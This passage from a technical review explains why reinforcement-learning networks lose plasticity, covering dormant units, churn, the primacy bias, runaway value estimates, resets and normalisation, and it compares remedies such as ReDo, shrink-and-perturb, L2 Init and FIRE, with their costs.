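After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, less than 0.1% of the error remains along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.7, while about 90% remains along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. A network can therefore learn a new task in the steps available only if nearly all the error lies along directions with enough curvature. The collapsed network with the diamond and the cross is a small example, since nearly all the difference between the objects lies along a direction that is almost flat.

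Prakash and colleagues also proved that in an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, scrambling the pixels in the digit tasks doesn't change the matrix that determines these speeds. A newly scrambled task is therefore no harder in itself, so the slowdown must come from what training on earlier tasks did to the network.

One attempt to prevent the collapse combined a penalty on large weights with a term that rewards a high effective rank, and it preserved plasticity on all four benchmarks tested. The rank term alone failed on all four, which is strong evidence that a falling feature rank isn't the whole cause of plasticity loss. The weight penalty alone failed on the ImageNet tasks.

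These results don't fully establish that spectral collapse "drives" loss of plasticity, the word used in the paper's title. Neither term acts on the Hessian directly, and both could help in other ways. For example, one of the four benchmarks was the ant task with changing friction, where Grieco and colleagues had shown that a weight penalty works largely by keeping the agent's actions varied.

Lyle and colleagues had earlier found a seemingly opposite change. They trained a network on changing targets and compared it with a copy whose weights they moved by equally long steps in random directions. The largest eigenvalues grew in both, but much faster in the trained network, where reducing the error on some inputs also began to increase it on others. The two findings are compatible. The learning rate has to be small enough for the direction with the most curvature, so a few very large eigenvalues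 slow progress in all other directions.

### Weaker gradients and churn

New data can also have too little influence on training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, consider an agent that keeps all its experience in a replay buffer. After k episodes, the latest one makes up 1/k of the data. If the network already fits the older data and its targets haven't changed, the gradient at the start of the next round of training comes only from the latest episode, scaled by 1/k. That weight is 1% for the 100th episode and 0.01% for the 10,000th. If designers change the reward after 10,000 episodes, the first episode with the new reward is outnumbered 10,000 to one by episodes with the old reward.

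Most replay buffers have a size limit, so the share of new data eventually stops falling. Moving targets add a second source of gradient. When Wu and colleagues made the agent sample recent experience more often, several standard algorithms learned better. That fits their explanation, but the improvement could also come from recent experience being more relevant to what the agent currently does. They count the dilution of new data as a cause of plasticity loss, but it is a property of the data. It could slow down even a network that had lost no plasticity, since a fresh network trained on the same buffer would see the same mixture.

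Churn is the unintended change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the current training batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied how it builds up. An update on input x changes the output for another input x′ by roughly

change at x′ = −η × (error at x) × K(x, x′),

where K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs. The table of these products for all pairs of inputs is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If the collapsed network trains only its output weights, then raising the value of the red cross by 1 raises the value of the red diamond by 0.9999. The healthy network would leave the diamond's value unchanged.

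The same overlap lets a network apply what it learns about one input to similar ones, so churn is harmful only when the inputs need different outputs. In reinforcement learning, an accidental change in the value estimates also changes which actions the agent prefers, which then affects the targets for later estimates. Tang and Berseth describe a cycle in which such changes compound and bias the updates.

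In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that as their agents lost plasticity, the rank of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) fell and churn increased. Reducing churn helped preserve the rank and improved learning. But it also changed the size of the ordinary updates, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced churn alone.

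Several kinds of damage may have a similar effect on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Disentangling the Causes* compares networks damaged by large targets, networks damaged by dead units, and leaky-ReLU networks damaged by memorising random labels. In all of them, the NTK came to have heavy overlap between the gradients for different inputs. But the rank of the NTK depends on the inputs as well as the network. In one environment in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, the rank changed with the size of the room, because a randomly moving agent sees fewer distinct views in a larger room.

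### Symptoms and causes

Lyle and colleagues tested several of these explanations together in 2023. They trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks in which the agent sees an image, usually has to choose its class, and receives a reward for the right answer. They recorded the size and rank of the weights, the rank of the features, and the number of inactive units. Each measure rose with plasticity in one task and fell as plasticity rose in another. For example, larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less on handwritten digits. They concluded that none of the four was the cause of plasticity loss.

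This rules out a single cause, but not several causes that interact. *Disentangling the Causes*, which has some of the same authors, points out that dead units don't pass on the gradients that would make weights grow. Small weights can therefore be a sign that most of a network's units are dead. Large weights and dead units could both do harm, yet the networks with larger weights might look healthier.

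On this view, each mechanism can cause plasticity loss independently, so blocking one leaves the others. In *Disentangling the Causes*, combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights almost eliminated plasticity loss in a variety of synthetic tests. But a diagnosis from one kind of training may not hold for another. The weight penalty interfered with learning in Atari agents, and Juliani and Ash (2024) found in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that several remedies developed for other settings failed in agents that learn only from fresh experience, and that some were worse than doing nothing.

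Wang and colleagues proved that a network can score well on some popular measures and still be completely unable to learn a new task. In one of their constructions, with 100 inputs for example, the network's features separate 98 inputs perfectly and have an effective rank of 98. The other two inputs produce no activity, and the output weights are all zero. The new task is only to give different answers to those two inputs. The output weights can't change because the features are inactive on these inputs, and no gradient reaches the features because the output weights are zero, so the network never learns anything. A wide enough random network would very probably remove nearly all the error in a single step.

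Wang and colleagues built this example deliberately and don't expect ordinary training to produce it. But it shows a general weakness of rank, which measures how many distinctions a network makes, not whether it makes the one the next task needs. They propose a measure based on how large and how consistent the gradients are on the new task. It was more reliable than measures that ignore the task's labels at predicting which saved networks would learn best. But it requires examples of what the agent should learn, so designers can't use it to certify in advance that an agent will be able to learn any concept they might later think of.

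### Which changes block a new concept?

A new concept is completely blocked only if no gradient reaches the weights that could represent it, as in the construction by Wang and colleagues. A dead unit can't learn, but other units may be able to represent the concept instead, and some dead units can recover. Lyle and colleagues showed in 2024 that if normalisation comes before the ReLU, a dead unit's input still affects the scale of its neighbours, so the unit receives a small gradient. Adam can enlarge the resulting step enough to revive it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a proposed milder form of blockage, in which a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero is "mutually frozen" and changes only very slowly.

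Large weights in normalised layers, nearly flat directions, diluted data and churn usually slow the learning of a new concept without preventing it. Representation collapse also slows learning as long as some trace of the distinction remains, such as the 0.01 in the collapsed network. If the last layer represents two inputs identically, no output weights can separate them until the earlier layers change.

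Most of the failures researchers have examined closely look like delays. When Lyle and colleagues trained copies of their 2023 agents on random targets, the later copies improved more slowly but didn't level off at a higher error. In principle, such a network could still learn the task with more time or larger effective steps.

A delay can also determine which concept a network uses. Suppose the collapsed network must value red crosses above blue diamonds. Either colour or shape would distinguish them, but the network's colour feature is much stronger, so gradient descent mostly uses colour. As in the maze example, the shape feature then gets little further training.

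## What is the primacy bias, and why does resetting an agent cure it?

The primacy bias is an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) took the name from psychology in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. There it describes people who generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones. They found that they could often cure an agent by resetting part or all of its network to random weights and training it again on the experience it had already collected. This result is consistent with early concepts hardening in the weights, but later researchers traced much of the damage to value estimates that grow without limit, and they prevented it without resets.

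### Too much training on too little data

An agent with a replay buffer trains more on its early experience than on its recent experience, simply because the early experience has been in the buffer for longer. Suppose the agent stores everything, makes r updates per step and draws B random experiences for each update. By step T, it has drawn the experience from step t about

B × r × ln(T / t)

times. With batches of 256 and one update per step, a million steps of training draw the experience from step 10,000 about 1,200 times and the experience from step 500,000 about 180 times. A higher replay ratio multiplies both numbers.

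Nikishin and colleagues exaggerated this imbalance to see how much harm it could do. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In a condition they call heavy priming, the agent collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally with one update per step. After almost a million new steps, the primed agents still hadn't recovered. Penalizing large weights didn't help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

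The primed agents might have collected bad data, since a robot that can't run gathers little experience of running. Nikishin and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same robot, where SAC with nine updates per step performed poorly even without artificial priming. They gave the failing agent's buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The fresh agent soon added better experience of its own, but the old data had been good enough to get it started. The failing agent couldn't learn from the same data, so the problem was in its weights.

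### Resetting the weights and keeping the data

The remedy follows from the transplant. Nikishin and colleagues reset some of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals, kept the replay buffer, and continued training. They tried this on three agents. SPR had only 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 Atari games. SAC and DrQ control simulated bodies, SAC from measurements of the body and DrQ from images.

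| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | all | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000.

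These are the best scores over several settings, and the effect of resets varied with the replay ratio. At SAC's usual replay ratio of 1, resets lowered the score from 500 to 401, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They raised it from 459 to 628 at a ratio of 9, from 301 to 651 at 32, and from 39 to 520 at 256. Resets did little for SAC as people normally run it, and mainly allowed it to make many more updates on the same data without its performance collapsing.

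A reset agent loses its skill at once but usually regains it quickly, within a few thousand steps on one running task. Its new network learns from a buffer that is already full, so it starts with a large and varied set of experience and draws everything collected before the reset equally often. After a reset at step 800,000 of a million-step run, the new network trains on each earlier experience about 57 times and on the experience from step 900,000 about 27 times, a much smaller imbalance than before. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that resets alone are not enough because some imbalance remains.

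When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time. Agents such as PPO keep no replay buffer, so they need another way to carry knowledge across a reset, such as training the new network to copy the old one.

Two further tests ruled out simpler explanations. Resetting to the original random weights worked about as well as resetting to new ones, so the original weights had not been unlucky. Resetting only the Adam optimiser's running averages made almost no difference, so stale averages were not the main problem.

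### The last layer and the features below it

SPR's result is the most relevant to the agent's ontology. Resetting only its last layer worked best, and this replaced the weights that combine the features but kept the features themselves. Resetting the last two layers did slightly worse, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. The early features must therefore have been good enough to support a better policy. SPR seems mostly to have needed new weights on its old features, which isn't a revision of its ontology.

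The features may still have changed after the reset, because they weren't frozen and the new output weights gave them different gradients. SPR's features may also be unusually good. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) describes how SPR learns to predict its own representations several steps ahead, which trains its features on more than rewards and value estimates. The harm from a full reset doesn't prove that the old features were the right ones, because with only 100,000 steps per game, the agent has little time to replace them.

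Other agents benefited from deeper resets. DrQ did slightly better when Nikishin and colleagues reset three layers instead of one. BBF, a larger successor to SPR, more strongly resets the early layers that process the image than its predecessor did. Its early features may have needed some disturbance, but BBF differs from its predecessor in several other ways, so its success isn't enough to show that they did. Layers are also a crude unit for a reset. Sokar and colleagues found that, in Atari games at high replay ratios, resetting only dormant units worked better than resetting a whole layer.

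### More updates need more resets

Experience is often hard to collect, especially with a physical robot, so researchers want to learn more from each step by making more updates. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used resets to make about ten times as many updates as usual, and their agents performed significantly better on both Atari games and control tasks. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists replay ratios (updates per step) of up to 128 for these agents.

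D'Oro and colleagues argue that every update uses up some of the network's ability to learn and generalise. At a high replay ratio, the network loses this ability before the agent has collected enough data, so they reset the network more often. The software library nnabla-rl, which includes their version of SAC, resets it every 2.56 million updates by default, or every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step.

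This explains why the reset schedule should follow the number of updates, but not what the updates damage. If they harden the features, any agent that trains this hard should eventually need new features. If they damage something else, it may be possible to prevent that damage and keep the features.

### Values that run away

SAC's value network, called the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, its target is

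reward + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state, s′. The buffer contains s′ but often doesn't contain a′, so the critic has to guess the value of an action it has never seen. The policy network, called the actor, makes this worse, because it learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly, including actions that the critic overrates.

Suppose every reward, and therefore every true value, is zero, but the critic starts with an estimate of 1 and always rates the unseen action 10% above the one in the buffer. With γ = 0.99, the first target is 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. Once the critic has learnt this target, the next is 1.089², and after 100 rounds the estimate is about 5,000. Normally the agent would correct its estimate by trying the overrated action and getting no reward, but it collects no new experience during heavy priming.

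Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, found this kind of divergence when they repeated the priming experiment. They used a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, and made up to 100,000 updates on 1,000 steps of experience. Rewards in this task are at most 1 per step, so no true discounted value can exceed 100. The critic's estimates began at a sensible level and then exploded, even for the experience in the buffer, which it had trained on. An overfitted critic should be accurate on that data and wrong only elsewhere.

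Hussing and colleagues also found that many primed agents recovered, though those with more priming took longer to start learning. In some that didn't recover, the value estimates crashed from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the representation fell with them. If the rank fell far enough, the agent could get stuck, which may be what happened to the four-legged robot. So bad value estimates can damage the representation, and someone who looked only at the features afterwards might mistake this damage for the original cause.

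Two interventions support this explanation. When Hussing and colleagues kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer during priming, the divergence shrank greatly but didn't disappear. When they replaced Adam with simple gradient descent with momentum, in networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU, the divergence almost disappeared. It also occurred without priming in a humanoid task with 32 updates per step, where values exploded at arbitrary times during training. A bias towards first experiences can't easily explain that timing.

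Runaway values can also explain the buffer transplant. The fresh agent trained from the start on data that covered many more states and actions, so its critic had to guess the values of fewer unseen ones. The transplant showed that the fault lay in the failing agent's weights, but not whether those weights had overfitted to early experience or were producing runaway values. Nikishin and colleagues themselves noticed that resets could rescue agents whose values had diverged. Without a reset, such values hadn't returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps.

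### Normalisation instead of resets

If runaway values cause the failure, preventing them should make resets unnecessary. Hussing and colleagues tested this by dividing the critic's final representation x by its length:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

Dividing each feature vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into (0.6, 0.8). Longer feature vectors can no longer produce larger values, so the scale of the values has to come from the output weights. With this one-line change, values no longer diverged during priming, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed.

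The change also worked in ordinary training. Across 15 control tasks, normalised agents with 8 updates per step and no resets did about as well on average as standard SAC with 32 updates per step and resets. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour, while the normalised agent learned well even with one update per step. Resets may have failed there because the agent didn't find enough reward before each reset.

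A normalised agent keeps the features it forms early, so its success counts against the idea that old features by themselves stop an agent from learning. Features may still harden in standard agents, since normalisation affects training from the first update and may lead the network to form better features. The normalised agents still did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting only the actor recovered much of that drop, and resetting both networks gave the best average results.

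In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) replaced resets with weight normalisation, which returns the weights in the agent's first two layers to a fixed length after every update. On 25 control tasks, their agent made 5 updates per step and was competitive with BRO, which makes 10 updates per step, resets its networks and has about eight times as many weights. Removing weight normalisation reduced performance more than removing any other part they tested.

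Palenicek and colleagues blame the failures they saw on growing weights rather than value errors. On one dog task, the agent without weight normalisation learned unreliably even though its value errors varied little. In a normalised network, weights change direction more and more slowly as they grow, as in Lyle and colleagues' experiments with random labels. However, in their shorter paper, *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025), Palenicek and colleagues blame both exploding value errors and growing weights. Their method may help with both, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

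Resets are even less informative about the cause. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 tasks. At 16 updates per step, full resets were the most reliable remedy across the two sets of tasks. They also reduced overestimation (how far the critic's estimates exceeded the agent's actual returns) and overfitting (the critic's error on unseen experience relative to its error on training data), often more than methods designed for those problems. A reset removes whatever has gone wrong in the weights, so an agent that recovers after one could have had any of several problems.

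Normalisation and resets can also work together. Nauman and colleagues found that layer normalisation with full resets was the best pairing on the DeepMind Control Suite, although layer normalisation did badly on a set of robot-arm tasks. *SimBa* (2024) describes a normalised network that, even without resets, kept improving as the replay ratio rose to 16. Adding resets improved it further. BRO also uses layer normalisation, but in the *SimBa* experiments it failed to learn at any replay ratio without resets.

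### How much of the bias is hardened representation?

Separating the effects of damaged representations from those of runaway values requires agents with only one of the two problems. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, found agents with damaged representations but no runaway values by training SAC with very wide critics and no normalisation. On a simulated cheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the units in the critic's last hidden layer were dormant and its effective rank had fallen. Yet the critic's value estimates stayed in the hundreds, and the agent's performance kept improving through 60,000 steps.

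A two-legged walker did worse with only 4 updates per step. In 31 of 64 runs, the critic's error grew so large that an automatic check stopped training. How much the critic's values had grown by step 15,000 helped predict which runs would fail, while the share of dormant units predicted no better than chance. None of a further 32 runs with layer normalisation failed this way, compared with 17 of 32 matching runs without it. But in the pairs where neither run failed, the normalised agent earned only about a third as much reward as the other agent, so a critic can learn badly even when its values are sensible.

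Resets also helped the cheetah. The agent with resets finished ahead in all six pairs of runs that Bu and colleagues compared, even though the values of the agent without resets hadn't diverged. Something else was holding that agent back, and its damaged representation is an obvious candidate. But these runs were short, and when they continued one cheetah run to 200,000 steps, its values grew past 1,000 and its performance fell to less than half its best.

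Overfitting is a more plausible explanation in Atari. At high replay ratios, SPR had low training error and large weights, which Nikishin and colleagues consider possible signs of overfitting, whereas Hussing and colleagues' diverging critics had enormous training errors. The effect of resets also depended on the length of SPR's targets, which combine the next n actual rewards with the agent's own estimate of later rewards, multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and n = 20, that factor is about 0.82, so errors in the estimate should feed back less strongly than with a smaller n. But the target is noisier because it contains more chance events, and this gives the network more to overfit. Resets improved SPR by up to 40% at n = 20 and not at all at n = 3, as one would expect from overfitting.

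Control from images may be another exception to the value account. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a critic's loss of plasticity becomes catastrophic unless plasticity is restored early in training. The paper proposes adjusting the replay ratio to the critic's current plasticity, so that the agent makes many updates only when its network can still learn from them.

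For SAC at high replay ratios, bad value estimation probably accounts for most of the complete failures. Damaged representations and problems in the actor may explain part of the remaining shortfall. In SPR, overfitting seems more important than runaway values, but the success of last-layer resets suggests that much of the overfitting was in the output weights. None of this is good evidence that the agents could not replace their early concepts, since the task never changed.

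Resetting an agent but keeping its buffer could even restore a concept that the designers want to remove. Suppose the maze agent had stored its experience with red diamonds and then with red crosses. After a reset, the new network would train on both, and redness would be the only feature that all the rewarded objects shared. The network would probably learn to head for red again, unless the designers deleted the diamond mazes or changed their stored rewards.

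## Which other remedies keep a network able to learn, and what do they cost?

Researchers have also developed gentler remedies than full resets. Some replace only the units a network barely uses, while others shrink every weight slightly, add new weights beside the old ones, or pull the weights back towards their starting values. Most can restore a network's ability to learn, at least in small networks. But a remedy that disturbs the network less leaves more of the old concepts in place, and several of these methods are designed to protect whatever the network currently uses.

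### Replacing units that do little

A network starts with small random weights and learns well from them. Ordinary training supplies such weights only once, so Dohare and colleagues designed an algorithm, continual backpropagation, that keeps supplying them. After each gradient step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here, h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
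2. It counts the mature units, meaning those that have gone more than a set number of updates since their last reset.
3. It multiplies that count by a small replacement rate ρ and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it gives the mature unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

A new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. It also has zero utility, so without the age limit the algorithm would soon replace it. The limit gives gradient descent time to build up the outgoing weights. The algorithm replaces units slowly. In the experiment with a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, ρ was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

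That network lost no plasticity and reached 76% accuracy on all 100 classes. In the earlier version of the work by Dohare and colleagues, a network with continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th two-class ImageNet task than on the first. The ant with constant friction kept improving for 50 million steps, but it also needed a small penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the results depended heavily on the settings. The ant is weaker evidence than the image tasks because Grieco and colleagues traced much of its collapse to actions that had stopped varying.

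ReDo, the procedure that resets dormant units, is simpler because it needs only a periodic check of each unit's activity on a batch of data, with no ages or running averages. Sokar and colleagues tested whether the choice of units matters by resetting a preset share of them every 1,000 steps, starting at 10% and falling to zero. Performance collapsed when they chose units at random or chose the most active ones, so resetting helps only if it replaces units that the agent can spare. Making the network four times as wide helped much less than using ReDo at the normal width.

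### Shrinking every weight

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) studied a failure that occurs even when the task stays the same. An 18-layer network was trained on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. It fitted the training images perfectly but classified only 74.4% of held-out images correctly, compared with 78.0% for a fresh network trained on everything at once. Even a few passes over the first half reduced accuracy somewhat. With other learning rates and batch sizes the network could match the fresh one, but training then took as long as starting again. The final weights in those cases bore little resemblance to those from the first round, which suggests that the networks caught up by forgetting what they had learnt first.

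Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight before the next round of training:

θ ← λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

In practice, the noise is a scaled-down set of fresh random weights, so *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the new weights as λθ + γθ_init, where θ is the current weights and θ_init is a fresh initialisation. Setting λ to 1 and γ to 0 continues training as usual, while setting λ to 0 and γ to 1 gives a full reset.

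In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λᴸ. If λ is between 0 and 1, the ranking of the classes stays the same but the network becomes less confident. If the scores of two classes differ by 4, the network assigns the higher one a probability of 98%. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the difference shrinks to 0.86 and the probability to 70%. The network now has sizeable errors on the old images too, so old and new images both influence the next updates, whereas without shrinking the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones.

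When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images, a network with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch after every batch and trained much faster. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking damaged what the network had learnt and didn't fully close the accuracy gap with retraining from scratch.

The method needs careful tuning. Dohare and colleagues applied it after every update on the scrambled-digit tasks and almost eliminated plasticity loss, but only within a narrow range of settings. Outside that range, it made plasticity loss worse. A weight penalty without noise was less effective and left the network with more dead units and a lower effective rank than ordinary training.

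### Adding weights instead of removing them

Plasticity injection, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* introduces, erases nothing. It splits the network into early layers, which compute features z, and a "head", which turns them into values. It then freezes the head and adds two more with identical random weights:

output = h_old(z) + h_new(z) − h_copy(z)

Only h_new and the early layers continue to train. At first, h_new and h_copy cancel, so the output stays the same. If the old head gives a state a value of 5 and h_new and h_copy each give 0.3, the total is 5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5. To raise the total to 7, training has to raise h_new to 2.3.

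The injection doesn't change the agent's behaviour at that moment or the number of trainable weights, so it can help diagnose why an agent has stalled. The paper describes tests with Double DQN, a more reliable version of DQN, on 57 Atari games. In Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving doubled its score after an injection, which suggests it had lost plasticity. In Assault, the injection made no difference because the agent had to discover a use for an action that hadn't mattered before.

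In tests with three runs per game, a single injection a quarter of the way through training gave an overall score about 20% higher than other remedies applied mid-training. An agent that started with a small network and grew it by injection matched one that had a larger network from the start, and saved about 20 hours on an A100 GPU. However, each injection adds to the memory and time the agent would need with the small network alone. Injection also preserves the network's outputs, so it is a poor remedy for value estimates that have already diverged.

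### Pulling weights back to where they started

Regularisation towards the initial weights, called L2 Init, makes the return to a fresh network gradual. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* defines it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here, θ₀ is the network's weights before training. A weight that strongly affects the current loss can stay away from its starting value, while a weight that doesn't drifts back toward it. With the learning rate and λ both set to 0.01, plain gradient descent halves an unused weight's distance from its starting value in about 3,500 steps.

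L2 Init did at least as well as continual backpropagation on four of five sequences of image tasks. Networks trained with a standard penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, still lost much of their plasticity on the tasks with random labels. Pulling the weights towards a new random target at every step worked much worse than pulling them towards a fixed starting point. These networks had only about 100 units in each fully connected layer, and the paper didn't test reinforcement-learning agents or measure forgetting. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), L2 Init sped up continued training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 more than it sped up training from scratch.

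Klein and colleagues point out one drawback: the initial weights contain no knowledge of the task. They describe a variant that sorts the weights by size before comparing them with the initial ones. If two weights swap values, from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.1, L2 Init adds a penalty of 0.32λ and the variant adds none. Individual weights can then move far with little penalty, provided their overall distribution stays similar.

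### Resetting without the drop in performance

The temporary loss of skill after a reset could be dangerous for a physical robot. *AltNet* (December 2025) avoids this with two networks that share a replay buffer. Both learn, but only one acts. At regular intervals, the algorithm resets the acting network and lets the other take over, so a freshly reset network never acts. With one update per step, the networks swap roles every 100,000 steps.

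On four simulated control tasks, the area under AltNet's learning curve was on average 38% larger than for plain SAC and 12% larger than for SAC with ordinary full resets. It was 6% larger than for an ensemble that resets one member at a time but sometimes lets the newly reset member act. Shrinking both networks so that together they had as many weights as one SAC network barely changed the results, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. The agent still has to train two networks, however.

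Resetting single units can also destabilise an agent. New incoming weights change the unit abruptly, and zeroing its outgoing weights changes the inputs to the next layer. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, published in July, therefore move each unit only part of the way to a fresh one:

incoming weights ← (1 − r) × old weights + r × new random weights

outgoing weights ← (1 − r) × old weights

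The fraction r depends on how the unit's utility, measured by the size of the gradients of its incoming weights, compares with the average in its layer. Units at or below the average get the maximum r. With the paper's settings, a unit 10% above the average gets about a third of the maximum, and a unit 20% above gets about 8% of it.

They trained a version of the ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the reward fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for 4 million steps. Of the methods tested, only partial resets had no collapses in 15 runs. That difference depends partly on the threshold, since ReDo also had no collapses when they required a fall of 10,000. With a threshold of 4,000, every method that fully resets individual units collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

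Partial resets also did best on a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, ending with a score of 0.200, while no other method ended above 0.167. They finished well ahead on miniature Atari games too, though with only five runs and widely varying results.

### Evening out the weight matrices

Shrink-and-perturb weakens all of a network's features by about the same proportion. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, published in February, instead change how strong the features are relative to each other. A trained weight matrix usually amplifies some directions in its input far more than others. FIRE replaces it with the closest matrix that amplifies all of them equally, where "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes to the weights. For a matrix W, the exact solution is

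W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which keeps the directions of W but sets all its singular values to 1.

Suppose a layer passes on colour with a strength of 1 and shape with a strength of 0.01. The exact solution would give both a strength of 1. To save time, Han and colleagues approximate it by repeating a simple calculation, usually five times, which adds less than 1% to training time. Here, five repetitions would raise the strength of shape to only about 0.08. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that evening out the matrices limits the curvature of the loss, keeps units active and favours a high effective rank.

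Their language-model experiment shows that a reset can erase too much. They trained a GPT model with 0.1 billion weights on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and a larger set of web pages. Fully resetting the model before the second stage gave worse results than not resetting it, even though the model had lost some plasticity by then. The gap narrowed when the first stage lasted longer, because the model without a reset did worse. Shrink-and-perturb helped, and FIRE helped more, even after the longest first stage. Full resets can work well for agents that quickly relearn a game from a buffer, but a language model has much more to relearn.

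FIRE also did well on images, though a method that shrinks weights according to the data beat it on one of the three datasets. Continual backpropagation and ReDo did poorly on images. Han and colleagues argue that this is because keeping a network able to fit its training data does little to help it classify new images. On three Atari games, FIRE beat a full reset in one and was competitive in the other two, while plasticity injection did poorly. The old data were still available in all the experiments, and the language model was tiny by current standards.

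### Refitting a policy before it goes online

Some agents learn first from a fixed set of recorded experience and then from their own. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the first stage makes an agent less able to learn in the second. They trained agents to move a simulated ant through a maze, giving each agent between 250,000 and 2 million updates on recorded data. All the agents scored about the same at the end of this stage, but those with more updates had fewer active units in their policy networks and improved less afterwards, and the longest-trained agents barely improved. This doesn't establish that inactive units were the cause, because longer training could have changed the agents in other ways.

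One remedy, REFIT, creates a fresh policy network and temporarily freezes a random share of its units. It trains the rest to copy the old policy's actions on the recorded data, then unfreezes everything and lets the agent learn online. ITER, an earlier method, makes such copies repeatedly during training. Across 16 tasks, REFIT raised the total score of a standard algorithm, IQL, from 826 to 1,119. A rival add-on reached 1,004, but a single puzzle task accounts for more than half of REFIT's 115-point lead. With another algorithm, Cal-QL, REFIT raised the total from 831 to 1,000.

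REFIT replaces only the policy and keeps the old value networks. This is surprising because *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* describes tests that applied plasticity injection to either the policy or the value network of agents that learn from images, and the results pointed to the value network as the main bottleneck. Which network needs repair may therefore depend on how the agent was trained.

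### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it erases | What it keeps | Old data needed? | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Least-used units | All other units | No | Tracking utilities and ages | 18-layer image network; ant for 400 million steps |
| ReDo | Dormant units | Active units | No, only a batch to measure activity | Periodic checks; a threshold to tune | 17 Atari games; ant for 400 million steps |
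| Shrink-and-perturb | Part of every weight | Most of the learnt ranking of answers | Not for the step itself | Careful tuning; some relearning | Language model with 0.1 billion weights |
| Plasticity injection | Nothing | Old head, frozen | No | More memory and time | 57 Atari games, 200 million frames each |
| L2 Init | Weights that current data don't need, gradually | Weights in use | No | Can slow learning | Image networks with up to 18 layers |
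| AltNet | Each whole network in turn | The other network and the buffer | Usually a replay buffer | Training two networks | Four control tasks, 1 million steps each |
| Calibrated partial resets | Part of each unit, mostly the less useful ones | Most of the more useful units | No | Reset strength to tune | Ant for 400 million steps |
| FIRE | Differences in strength between directions | The directions themselves | Assumed in all tests | Under 1% more training time; a small drop at most in image tests | Language model with 0.1 billion weights |
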